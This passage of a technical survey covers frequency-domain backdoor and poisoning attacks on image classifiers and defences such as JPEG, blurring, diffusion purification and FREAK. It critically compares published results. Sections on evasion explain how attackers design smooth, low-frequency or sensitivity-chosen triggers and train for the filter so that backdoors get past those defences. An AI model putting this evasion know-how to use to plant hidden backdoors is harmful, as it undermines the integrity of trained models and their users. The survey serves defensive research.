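Clean pictures also need the most queries. With n rings, a picture whose label never changes needs n + 2 queries, so a customer who pays per query would pay several times the normal price for most traffic. Computing time is less of a problem. On CIFAR-10, the defence took about 0.02 seconds per picture for attacks that resizing defeats, and 0.11 to 0.12 seconds for the stripes and the smooth trigger. Most clean pictures would probably take about as long as those two. Two rival defences that rebuild the picture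 with a diffusion model averaged 1.7 and 6.2 seconds.

### Deleting the frequencies that a model relies on

A defender with access to the model's gradients can choose different frequencies to remove from each picture. Hammoud and colleagues extended FREAK into a purifier that computes an input's Fourier sensitivity map, sets the magnitudes of the most sensitive frequencies to zero, and uses a neural network to fill them in. They trained this network to match both the pixels of the original picture and the logarithms of its DFT magnitudes.

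They compared the purifier with ordinary filters on CIFAR-10 models that contained one of three frequency-based backdoors. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Filter | FIBA (low frequencies) | FTrojan (middle and high) | CYO (sensitive frequencies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% / 96.5% | 92.8% / 100% | 94.4% / 100% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 | 65.1% / 92.9% | 64.0% / 0% | 64.0% / 0% |
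| Low-pass | 33.2% / 71.4% | 32.7% / 7.1% | 26.4% / 7.1% |
| High-pass | 31.3% / 14.3% | 33.8% / 85.7% | 37.0% / 64.3% |
| JPEG | 83.8% / 92.9% | 85.1% / 0% | 86.9% / 0% |
| Autoencoder | 82.3% / 71.4% | 82.1% / 0% | 83.2% / 0% |
| FREAK, 25% deleted and rebuilt | 90.0% / 14.6% | 91.1% / 0.9% | 93.5% / 7.0% |
| FREAK, 50% deleted and rebuilt | 87.1% / 5.6% | 89.2% / 0.7% | 92.3% / 5.6% |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. Like JPEG, it stopped the two attacks that use higher frequencies but mostly failed against FIBA, because both methods are designed to keep the low frequencies. The plain low-pass filter was useless here because the models could barely classify the images it produced.

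The success rates for the ordinary filters are probably much less precise than they look. All of them are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 14 triggered pictures. With so few, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. Most of the FREAK rates aren't multiples of one fourteenth, so they seem to come from a larger test. FREAK's advantage is clearer in clean accuracy. It lost 0.9 to 2.5 points with 25% of the frequencies deleted, while JPEG lost about 7.5 to 9.

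FREAK's advantage did not carry over to ImageNet, where Hammoud and colleagues saw a much worse trade-off between clean accuracy and ASR. They think the method needs a different network and training objective for large pictures. Part of the difficulty may be the number of frequencies to rebuild. A quarter of the frequencies in each colour channel is 256 for a CIFAR-10 picture, but 12,544 for a 224 by 224 pixel picture.

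### When the attacker trains for the filter

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) introduced the CYO backdoor attack and looked for defences against it. An autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 almost completely disabled the backdoor, and JPEG at 20% compression reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 0%.

Both defences stopped working once the attacker prepared for them. Hammoud and Ghanem added compressed or autoencoded versions of the poisoned images to the training data, so the network also learned to recognise the trigger after processing. The ASR stayed above 80% at more than 25% JPEG compression, although clean accuracy had dropped by 10% by then. In their scenario the attacker runs the training, but someone who only contributes images could probably submit the processed versions too.

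This preparation makes the backdoor harder to install with few poisoned images. The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 when the defender does not filter the inputs.

| Attacker prepares for | 0.2% poisoned | 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72.3% | 99.4% |
| JPEG | 18.0% | 96.5% |
| Autoencoder | 22.9% | 93.6% |
| Both | 3.1% | 90.1% |

Preparing for a filter reduces the attack's success only slightly at the running case's 1% poisoning rate, but removes most of it at 0.2%. The possibility of a filter might therefore still deter an attacker who can add only a few images. The trigger in this attack also keeps its original frequencies, unlike the coarser chequerboard, so a defender cannot assume that a trigger is harmless because the filter weakens its frequencies.

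### Recovering unlearnable pictures

Someone who wants to train on an unlearnable dataset uses filters to defeat the owner's protection and regain accuracy on ordinary test images. They only have to process the training set because, unlike in a backdoor attack, there is no trigger to block at inference.

Earlier work used JPEG to remove faint high-frequency perturbations from unlearnable datasets and conversion to grey to remove low-frequency ones. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) instead study CUDA in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*. CUDA blurs every training picture with a small kernel specific to its class, so the network learns to recognise the blur instead of the object. A network trained on the blurred CIFAR-10 pictures got 23.3% of ordinary test images right. Accuracy rose to 93.2% when Kim and Sandoval-Segura blurred each test image with its own class's kernel,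 and fell to 6.4% when they used the next class's kernel.

A blur multiplies the strength of each frequency by some factor, whereas the triggers discussed so far mostly add a pattern. With small kernels, these factors probably differ most between classes at the higher frequencies. Kim and Sandoval-Segura combine two steps to hide the differences:

- They sharpen each picture with a kernel that subtracts part of the neighbouring pixels from the centre one. On average, this leaves the lowest frequency unchanged and makes the highest about four times as strong. The exact values vary at random from picture to picture.
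- They apply a whole-image DCT and keep only the lowest frequencies. Their setting of 30% for CIFAR-10 refers to the range of indices in each direction, so it keeps a block of roughly 10 by 10 coefficients out of 32 by 32.

They prefer the whole-image DCT to JPEG because it shows which frequencies carry the protection, while JPEG's separate blocks and colour channels obscure this.

The table shows test accuracy for the same type of network after different treatments of the training set. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

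| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.3% | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Blurred by class | 23.3% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| Blurred, then random sharpening | 29.0% | 27.3% | 6.3% |
| Blurred, then DCT filter | 37.5% | 21.1% | 40.8% |
| Blurred, then fixed sharpening and DCT filter | 72.6% | 50.9% | 42.6% |
| Blurred, then random sharpening and DCT filter | 78.5% | 53.3% | 43.1% |

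On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, neither sharpening nor the filter does much alone, but together they recover most of the lost accuracy. Sharpening also strengthens the high frequencies where the class-specific blurs differ, which may be why it needs the filter. Randomizing the sharpening adds only about 6 points on CIFAR-10, where fixed sharpening with the filter already reaches 72.6% accuracy.

On ImageNet-100, nearly all of the recovered accuracy comes from the DCT filter, which keeps only the lowest 5% of indices in each direction. Accuracy remains far below the 81.8% for clean training pictures and only slightly above the 38.7% from adversarial training, an older method that trains the network on deliberately perturbed pictures. The best share of frequencies to keep differed between datasets. Someone with only protected pictures would have no clean test set for choosing that share, and might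 recover less accuracy than these figures suggest.

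## Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian noise as defences

Blurring a picture also weakens its high frequencies, without a DCT or DFT. The usual choice is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, weighted by a bell curve. Other defences add Gaussian noise to the picture and then remove it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. "Gaussian-informed" is a loose label for these techniques, not the established name of one algorithm.

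### Why a Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter

Along a single row, the weight of a pixel at distance s is

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the width of the blur in pixels. Suppose the row contains a single wave that advances by an angle ω from one pixel to the next. The slowest possible wave has ω = 0, and a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel has ω = π. The blur averages the wave over all distances s:

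$$\int g(s)\,e^{i\omega(x-s)}\,ds=e^{i\omega x}\int g(s)\,e^{-i\omega s}\,ds=e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\,e^{i\omega x}$$

The last step follows from completing the square in the exponent. The wave keeps its frequency and the position of its crests, but its amplitude is multiplied by exp(−σ²ω²/2). This factor is another bell curve, highest at zero frequency, and it narrows as σ increases. For an image, the total factor is the product of the row and column factors.

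A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves a pattern at the highest frequency with 0.7% of its strength, and one at a quarter of that frequency with 73%. Software samples the Gaussian weights only at whole pixels, which raises the 0.7% to about 1.4%. The next table shows the effect of the same blur on several possible triggers.

| Change to the picture | Share left after a blur with σ = 1 |
|---|---|
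| Chequerboard with one-pixel squares | under 0.1% |
| Chequerboard with two-pixel squares | 8% |
| Single bright pixel, at its peak | 16% |
| Plain 3-by-3 square, at its centre | 78% |
| Tint of the whole picture | 100% |

A blur can remove fine chequered patterns and pixel-level noise, and it greatly weakens scattered dots, but it leaves most of a plain white square and nearly all of a gradual change in lighting.

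The blur also damages the picture. If the picture's power spectrum followed an exact 1/f² law, a blur with σ = 1 would remove roughly a sixth of the variation in a picture 32 pixels wide and an eighth in one 224 pixels wide. The actual loss depends on how much fine texture the picture has.

### Blurring the training images

FTrojan, one of the attacks in the FREAK tests, makes one small change at a middle frequency and another at the highest. Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the attack in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) and tested smoothing filters against it, including a Wiener filter, which smooths flat areas more than detailed ones. They poisoned 5% of the training images and filtered the training data before fitting the model.

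| Filter | Traffic signs, clean accuracy | Traffic signs, ASR | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.3% | 86.1% | 99.97% |
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 90.8% | 8.5% | 69.7% | 26.4% |
| Gaussian, 5 by 5 | 89.2% | 6.4% | 53.2% | 19.5% |
| Wiener, 3 by 3 | 92.9% | 3.5% | 70.2% | 9.2% |
| Wiener, 5 by 5 | 89.8% | 3.1% | 61.0% | 5.8% |

The attack still works on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images after the smaller Gaussian blur, probably because part of the trigger is in the middle frequencies. A common 3-by-3 blur, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ in each direction, would leave about 30% of the middle-frequency change and almost none of the high-frequency change.

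Wang and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that smoothing involves a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They describe filtering only the training data, and if the test images stayed sharp, part of the accuracy loss comes from the mismatch between the two sets. The 3-by-3 blur in *Checkerboard* caused a much smaller loss, which also casts doubt on their conclusion. The type of filter matters too. In Wang's tests, BM3D, a denoiser that averages similar patches from across the picture, also lowered the ASR, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points.

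### Blurring the test images

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) designed a clean-label attack to survive filtering. They measured how much a filter changes each DCT coefficient and chose their trigger from the coefficients it changes least. They then filtered the inputs to a trained CIFAR-10 model without retraining it.

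Both filters reduced the model's clean accuracy more than they reduced the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images on which the attack works. A Gaussian filter lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 57.3% but left the ASR at 86.1%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered accuracy to 76.5% and left the ASR at 88.7%. The paper gives the ASR without a filter as 95.6% in one place and 91.0% in two others, so the Gaussian filter reduced it by either 9.5 or 4.9 points.

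Yue and colleagues also built versions of the trigger at higher and lower frequencies. The second column below comes from the blur formula with an assumed σ of 1, because the paper doesn't give the filter's width.

| Position of the trigger | Strength left by the blur | ASR, no filter | ASR, Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the highest frequency | 1–2% | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| About a third of the highest (the main attack) | 61–67% | 91.0% | 86.1% |
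| Lower still | 79–85% | 88.2% | 84.7% |

The results follow the formula closely. Small differences between the last two rows mean little, because making the main trigger either slightly weaker or slightly stronger lowered its ASR after filtering to about 79%. In tests of FREAK, a Gaussian blur similarly stopped the higher-frequency attacks but not the low-frequency one.

The 4.3% overstates how well the filter works. An unpoisoned model scored 10% on the same measure, probably because the measure includes images of automobiles, the attacker's target class. If so, the filtered model recognised fewer than half of the automobiles.

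The lower-frequency triggers, which survive blurring, had to be stronger to work at all. Judging by the published image quality, the main trigger changes the picture about five times as much as the high-frequency one, measured by squared pixel differences, and the lowest-frequency trigger about nine times as much. A person might notice these larger changes more easily, although smooth changes can also be hard to see.

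### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by practising on clean pictures to which its developers have added known amounts of Gaussian noise. If x₀ is the original picture, the noisy version at step t is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

Here ε is a grid of independent random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and β sets how much noise each step adds. As t grows, the picture fades until what remains is mostly noise.

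Like camera noise, this noise has the same average energy at every frequency, while a photograph's energy falls as frequency rises. The ratio of picture to noise at each frequency is

$$R_t(u,v)=\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,|F(u,v)|^2}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

so the fine detail drowns first. For example, a common schedule raises β evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Relative to the picture's contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels after 100 steps and 157 after 300. Take a grey 32-by-32 picture that follows the 1/f² law and whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels. After 100 steps, the noise is stronger than the picture above about index 13 of 31. After 300 steps, only the coefficients below about index 4 still stand out, some 15 out of 1,024.

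To go back, a neural network looks at the noisy picture and estimates the noise in it, written ε̂. Rearranging the first equation gives an estimate of the clean picture:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

One estimate from a very noisy picture would be blurry, so the model moves only part of the way. It draws a slightly cleaner picture from a Gaussian distribution with mean

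$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\beta_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0+\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$$

and a small variance, then estimates the noise again. It repeats this until t reaches zero.

In diffusion purification, the defender adds noise to the image up to an intermediate step of the diffusion process, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The model rebuilds fine detail from what it has learned about clean images, so a trigger made of fine detail is unlikely to return. A smooth trigger changes low-frequency coefficients, which may still stand out from the noise, so the model could keep the trigger along with the real content.

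The main choice is how much noise to add. Suppose the trigger raises nine pixels of a grey picture by 100 levels each, so that the square root of its energy is 300 levels. A network tuned to this exact pattern can combine the evidence from all nine pixels. The trigger would then be about 7 times the standard deviation of the noise after 100 steps, 3.3 times after 200, and 1.9 times after 300. So 100 steps would probably not hide this trigger from a backdoored model. Using 300 steps might, but would also destroy most of the picture's detail.

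### Purifying the inputs to a backdoored model

May and colleagues tested this on models with real backdoors. Their method, Sancdifi, adds more noise to the parts of the picture that influence the model most:

1. Hide random parts of the picture 2,000 times and record how the model's scores change. This gives a map of the important pixels for each of the five most likely classes.
2. Mark the top 5% of pixels on each map. Depending on overlap, this covers between 5% and 25% of the picture.
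3. Add noise to the marked pixels up to step 300 of 1,000 (450 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet), and run the diffusion model backwards. After each step, restore the unmarked pixels from the input, so that they guide the reconstruction.
4. Do the reverse with noise up to step 100, changing only the pixels that were unmarked before. This is meant to weaken triggers that cover the whole picture.

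The table compares how Sancdifi and plain diffusion purification perform against a 3-by-3 BadNets patch. Each cell gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, then the ASR.

| Treatment of the input | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, 100 steps | 5 / 90% | 13 / 42% | 2 / 99% |
| Whole picture, 200 steps | 5 / 14% | 31 / 1% | 2 / 47% |
| Whole picture, 300 steps | 9 / 11% | 47 / 0% | 13 / 9% |
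| Sancdifi | 2 / 12% | 10 / 1% | 7 / 3% |

Plain purification needs 200 or 300 steps to stop the attack, which makes the model much less useful on CIFAR-100. Limiting the heavy noise to a small area avoids most of that damage. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, though, because one table in the paper gives the localized method's accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 as 10 points, while another gives 18 for what seems to be the same test.

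Sancdifi is less effective against some other triggers. On CIFAR-10, a patch computed to excite chosen neurons still succeeded 35% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a faint trigger across the whole picture succeeded 20% of the time with step 4 and 84% without it. Running step 4 for 150 steps instead of 100 lowered the success rate from 20% to 3%, but raised the accuracy loss from 5 to 15 points. WaNet's warp was easier to defeat, with an ASR of 2% or less on both datasets.

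May and colleagues call Sancdifi a black-box defence because it doesn't use the model's weights. But the maps alone take 2,000 queries per picture, which would be impractical for a customer who pays per query. The defender also needs a diffusion model trained on similar clean pictures. When May and colleagues used one trained on ImageNet to protect a CIFAR-100 model, the accuracy loss rose from 10 to 24 points and the ASR from 1% to 6%.

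ShrinkPad, a much simpler defence that shrinks the picture and pads the border, did about as well as Sancdifi on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the main network. However, it lowered accuracy by 16 points on Tiny-ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it left an ASR of 35% and 67% with two other networks. Sancdifi kept the ASR at 1% with both of those networks but lowered accuracy by 13 and 17 points.

### Tests without poisoned data

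Much of the work on diffusion purification concerns adversarial examples, not poisoning. In that setting, the model has no backdoor, and the attacker computes a small change to each test image that makes the model misclassify it.

In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) studied attacks of this kind that change a picture's DFT magnitudes, phases, pixels, or a combination of these. They added noise up to 15% of the full schedule and used three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. The "attacked" column shows the range across all the attacks.

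| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 70.1% | 1–13% | 64–67% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 76.0% | 0–2% | 75% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 78.8% | 0% | 77% |

The perturbations that fool ResNet-50 are mostly at high frequencies, while those that fool the transformers are at middle and low frequencies. Purification worked at least as well for the transformers as for ResNet-50, so it can remove some perturbations that a low-pass filter would keep. However, the attacks appear to have targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who also took the purifier into account would probably do better.

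In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) used attacks that account for the purifier. Their method, FreqPure, is designed to preserve the low frequencies that ordinary purification damages. They found that adversarial changes harm both magnitudes and phases more as frequency increases, whereas added noise disturbs every frequency. At each backward step, FreqPure therefore corrects the DFT of the diffusion model's estimate of the clean picture. It copies the low-frequency magnitudes from the input and keeps the low-frequency phases within a set distance of the input's phases. The high frequencies come from the diffusion model.

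On CIFAR-10, FreqPure's two corrections raised accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 71.7% to 77.4%, and accuracy on clean pictures from 91.8% to 92.2%. On ImageNet, FreqPure's accuracy under attack was 59.8%, while plain purification reached at most 48.2%. More noise did not always help plain purification, whose accuracy under attack rose from 40.6% at 20% of the schedule to 48.2% at 30%, then fell to 41.7% at 40%.

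These results may not apply to backdoors. An adversarial change is often fragile because the attacker fits it closely to one picture and one model. A backdoored model has trained on its trigger many times and may still respond to a damaged copy. The noise levels also suggest that triggers are harder to remove. Amerehi and Healy restored most of the accuracy with noise at 15% of the schedule, but in May's tests BadNets still succeeded on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 10%, and on 47% of Tiny-ImageNet images at 20%.

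As a backdoor defence, FreqPure would also have trouble with smooth triggers, because copying the input's low-frequency magnitudes would put part of the trigger back at every step. Pei and colleagues had no reason to test this, since their attacks mostly damaged higher frequencies.

### Purifying a training set faster

Running hundreds of denoising steps on every picture is slow for a large training set. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaces diffusion with a single pass through an autoencoder. The encoder turns a 32-by-32 picture into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors. The method replaces each vector with the closest match in a codebook of 512 learned vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the result. During training, a second network learns to tell real pictures from rebuilt ones, which pushes the decoder to produce sharp pictures.

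The limited codebook is the main defence. A small perturbation can survive only if it changes which codebook vector is closest, and even then the attacker has little control over what the decoder outputs. The defender doesn't need a clean dataset, because Branch and colleagues trained the purifier on the same poisoned dataset as the classifier. They reason that 99% of its images are clean, so the network mostly learns what clean images look like.

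These tests use three poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10. One is Narcissus, the clean-label backdoor from the Telltale tests. The other two, Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope, have no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular picture. Two versions of PureGen, an earlier defence, purify the training images in many small steps. One uses a diffusion model, and the other uses an energy-based model, which scores how natural a picture looks. Each cell shows the attack's success rate, then clean accuracy.

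| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 94.8% | 44.0% / 94.9% | 46% / 89.8% |
| JPEG | 0% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 92.9% | 0% / 90.4% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% / 90.9% | 1.6% / 91.0% | 0% / 91.5% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% / 93.0% | 1.4% / 92.9% | 0% / 87.5% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.8% | 1.6% / 94.6% | 0% / 91.4% |

All four defences stop nearly all the attacks, and the differences in success rate are too small to rank them. PureVQ-GAN's advantages are accuracy and speed. It is 1.9 points more accurate than the diffusion version of PureGen against Gradient Matching and 3.6 points more accurate against Narcissus, and the two are level on Bullseye Polytope. JPEG is competitive despite its age, since it is only 1 to 3 points less accurate than PureVQ-GAN and needs no training.

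Branch and colleagues say that PureVQ-GAN is more than 50 times faster than the iterative defences, but they publish no timings. The claim is plausible, since PureVQ-GAN uses one pass instead of hundreds. The actual speedup depends on network size, and the main version of PureVQ-GAN is large, with 300 million parameters. Training it also takes 100 passes through the dataset, so a defender with only one small training set might not save time overall.

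The paper reports that the rebuilt pictures differ from the originals by less than about 2.6 brightness levels on average (a signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels). Such a small error seems very unlikely, because the 8-by-8 grid describes 3,072 colour values with only 64 choices from 512 vectors, or 576 bits. Either the measurement or the description of the network is probably wrong.

None of the three attacks was designed to pass through the codebook. An ordinary autoencoder also stopped the CYO backdoor until the attacker prepared for it. PureVQ-GAN needs a similar test, with a trigger strong or smooth enough to consistently change which codebook vectors are chosen.

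## Triggers designed to pass frequency defences

Premise 4 is that an attacker cannot move a trigger to other frequencies and keep it effective. Several published attacks do this with success rates above 95%, so the premise is false as a general claim. But moving the trigger may still force the attacker to make it stronger, poison more images or accept a lower success rate. A defence that has any of these effects is useful even if attackers can sometimes beat it.

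Most of the evidence comes from papers that propose an attack. They usually test it against older defences and seldom let the defender respond.

### Triggers without high frequencies

The 2021 DCT detector relies on triggers having conspicuous high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues tested this weakness themselves by building a smooth trigger with almost no high-frequency energy. Simply blurring an existing pattern worked poorly. Five blurred patterns averaged an attack success rate of 75.54% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% to 76.29%, a drop that a user might well notice.

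They then searched for a smooth pattern that also pushed a trained classifier towards one class. With 10% of the training images poisoned, this trigger had an attack success rate of 97.25%, and clean accuracy was 84.54%. The attack success rate reached about 95% within one epoch, when the network's accuracy on the training data was still below 30%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to improve the detector by retraining it. Retraining on one blurred pattern gave 95.67% accuracy on that pattern, but the detector still missed other blurred patterns and the smooth trigger. Retraining on the smooth trigger gave 82.49% accuracy on that trigger and detected 89.37% of images with blurred patterns it had not seen. It probably generalised better because images with the smooth trigger are the closest to clean ones in the detector's internal features, so a boundary that separates them also separates easier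 cases. The retrained detector could still miss triggers that are harder to separate from clean images than the smooth one.

Rejecting the inputs that the retrained detector flagged lowered the smooth trigger's ASR from 97.25% to 19.72%, so the detector must have caught about 80% of the triggered images. If half the test images were clean, as in the paper's other tests, its accuracy of 82.49% implies a false-positive rate of about 15%, compared with 2.3% for the original detector on CIFAR-10. In the running case, the retrained detector would flag about 400 poisoned images and 7,300 clean ones, so only about one in 19 flagged images would be poisoned.

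Also removing the flagged images from the training set lowered the ASR only slightly more, to 18.03%. If this figure includes screening at inference, as the paper's wording suggests, the backdoor itself still worked about 89% of the time. This is plausible because catching 80% of 5,000 poisoned images leaves about 1,000 in the training set.

Smooth triggers can also undermine defences that examine the finished model. Meta Neural Analysis trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models to distinguish between them. On models with the smooth trigger, its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.0776. Guessing would give 0.5, so the ranking was almost completely reversed. Adding smooth triggers to the defence's training raised the AUC to 0.694, but accuracy was only 42.85%, perhaps because the threshold was badly chosen.

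### Triggers spread through the colour channels

Many defences assume that a trigger occupies a small area of the picture. *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, a later version of Wang, Yao and colleagues' FTrojan paper, describes a trigger that covers the whole picture, since changing one DCT coefficient adds a faint wave across it. FTrojan changes a middle and a high frequency in the colour channels, because people see fine colour detail less clearly than fine differences in brightness. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the main variant of the attack had an average ASR of 99.7% across five datasets.

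Defences that look for a compact trigger did badly. Neural Cleanse did not flag the backdoored models. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually constant. It let through 77% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 98% of triggered traffic signs. Februus removes the area that most influences the prediction and fills it in again. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ASR only from 99.6% to 76.7% and cut clean accuracy from 86.4% to 10.6%.

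Frequency defences have had more success. FREAK caught every FTrojan image in its ImageNet test, and blurring or mild JPEG compression usually stops the attack. FTrojan is therefore stronger evidence against defences that look for patches than against frequency defences. Converting every picture to grey would also remove a change confined to the colour channels, but the classifier would lose colour information.

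However, Wang and colleagues report that general outlier detectors failed to find FTrojan in the frequency domain. When 5% of the images were poisoned, poisoned images made up only 5% to 6% of those ranked most suspicious, hardly better than chance. These detectors probably give weight to all the coefficients, so an unusual but clean image stands out more than one with a few altered coefficients.

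### Triggers at low frequencies

FIBA, an attack first designed for medical images, blends the low-frequency magnitudes of a trigger image into those of the image being poisoned and leaves the phases unchanged. Because the trigger is in the low frequencies, low-pass filters and JPEG compression tend to preserve it.

FIBA's reported success on CIFAR-10 varies widely. Qiao and colleagues measured 68.8%, Hammoud and Ghanem between 90.1% and 95.9% depending on the poisoning rate, and Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, 98.9% to 99.3% depending on the network. The strength of the blend also seems to differ. In Qiao's tests, FIBA changed CIFAR-10 pixels by about 8 brightness levels (root mean square), compared with about 27 in Hammoud and Ghanem's, so a defence that stops one version may not stop the other.

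Qiao and colleagues introduced LFBA, which searches for a faint trigger among the low frequencies without access to the victim's model. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on each of five datasets. They then filtered the test images for CIFAR-10 models and compared LFBA with a version that could use the whole spectrum. The clean accuracy figures are for the LFBA model.

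| Filter on the test images | Clean accuracy | ASR, low frequencies only | ASR, whole spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 72.2% | 98.5% | 7.8% |
| Gaussian, 5 by 5 | 53.5% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BM3D, light | 88.3% | 99.1% | 13.6% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 82.7% | 89.8% | 9.5% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 76.2% | 75.9% | 8.5% |

The two versions work almost equally well without a filter, but only the low-frequency version still works after filtering. The larger Gaussian filter lowers the model's clean accuracy by 39 points but the low-frequency version's attack success rate by less than 3 points.

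JPEG compression damages LFBA more than blurring does, probably because the trigger is faint. The trigger changes pixels by about 1.6 levels (root mean square), and JPEG's rounding can erase small changes even at low frequencies.

LFBA also shows that choosing the pattern well can make up for much of the extra strength a low-frequency trigger would otherwise need. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, random noise needed about 49 times as much energy at low frequencies, and still worked less often. LFBA's searched pattern has only about half the energy of FTrojan's middle- and high-frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, yet both succeed almost every time. LFBA's trigger still needs a minimum strength, and its ASR on traffic signs fell below 20% when Qiao and colleagues weakened it enough.

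Qiao and colleagues conclude that frequency inspection cannot detect LFBA, but their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from their filter tests. They show that the average spectrum of 10,000 poisoned images resembles that of clean ones, but they do not report a detection rate. A trained detector could respond to combinations of coefficients that are not visible in an average.

### Triggers at frequencies that affect the model

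Hammoud and Ghanem chose frequencies for the CYO attack by how strongly they affect a classifier, regardless of whether they are low or high. They added one wave at a time to clean images, measured how often a clean model then misclassified them, and put the trigger at the frequencies that caused the most errors. They assume the attacker runs the training and knows the model's architecture.

With 1% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was about 99% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, and 87.7% on ImageNet. Half that rate was too little on ImageNet, where the ASR was 0.2%. Hammoud and Ghanem argue that a network picks up a trigger more easily at frequencies it already uses. They compared several choices on ImageNet:

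| Frequencies used | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Random, two versions | 53.9%, 56.9% | 60.5%, 66.1% |
| Least sensitive, faint trigger | 22.6% | 56.0% |
| Least sensitive, strong trigger | 0.3% | 92.8% |

The comparison with random frequencies supports the argument, since those triggers changed the pictures about as much as the main one did. The results for the least sensitive frequencies are harder to interpret. One trigger was fainter than the main one, and the other had about 40 times its energy. Oddly, the strong trigger almost never worked at 1% poisoning but nearly always did at 2%.

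Using unusual frequencies can also make a backdoor easier to find. Models with triggers at the least sensitive frequencies became much more sensitive to those frequencies, while the main attack changed the sensitivity map only slightly. A defender who inspects models might notice the larger change. Even so, FREAK caught nearly all CYO images.

In *WPDA*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) search the training images for suitable trigger frequencies. They use wavelets, short waves that capture position as well as frequency, and put the trigger where the images seem to contain the most information. They report an attack success rate of 98.12% on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned images among 50,000.

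A training-set screen has almost no room for error against an attack that uses only two poisoned images. If the original DCT detector caught each one at the 90.5% rate it achieved on BadNets, and the two outcomes were independent, it would miss at least one 18% of the time. It would also flag about 1,150 clean images. Song and colleagues say their attack bypasses most existing defences.

WPDA's way of choosing frequencies does not show what a network relies on. It averages signed wavelet coefficients, so large positive and negative values can cancel and give a region a low score. WPDA's success may come partly from other features of its design.

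### Triggers that barely change the spectrum

DUBA, an attack that Gao, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, challenges the assumption that poisoned images have unusual spectra. It hides fine detail from another image in a clean image, then replaces the result's DFT magnitudes with those of the clean image. At that stage the trigger is only in the phases, so a detector that checks only DFT magnitudes should find nothing. A DCT detector might still find it, because DCT coefficients depend on both magnitude and phase.

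DUBA then blends the poisoned and clean pictures in the DCT domain, twice. Gao and colleagues (not the group behind Telltale) describe this as deeper smoothing, but the DCT is linear, so the result is the same as blending the pixels. The step simply makes the trigger fainter. Their own tests show the cost of going too far. At roughly half the default strength the ASR was 95%, at a fifth it was 70%, and at a fiftieth it was 20%. (The strengths follow from the blending formula.)

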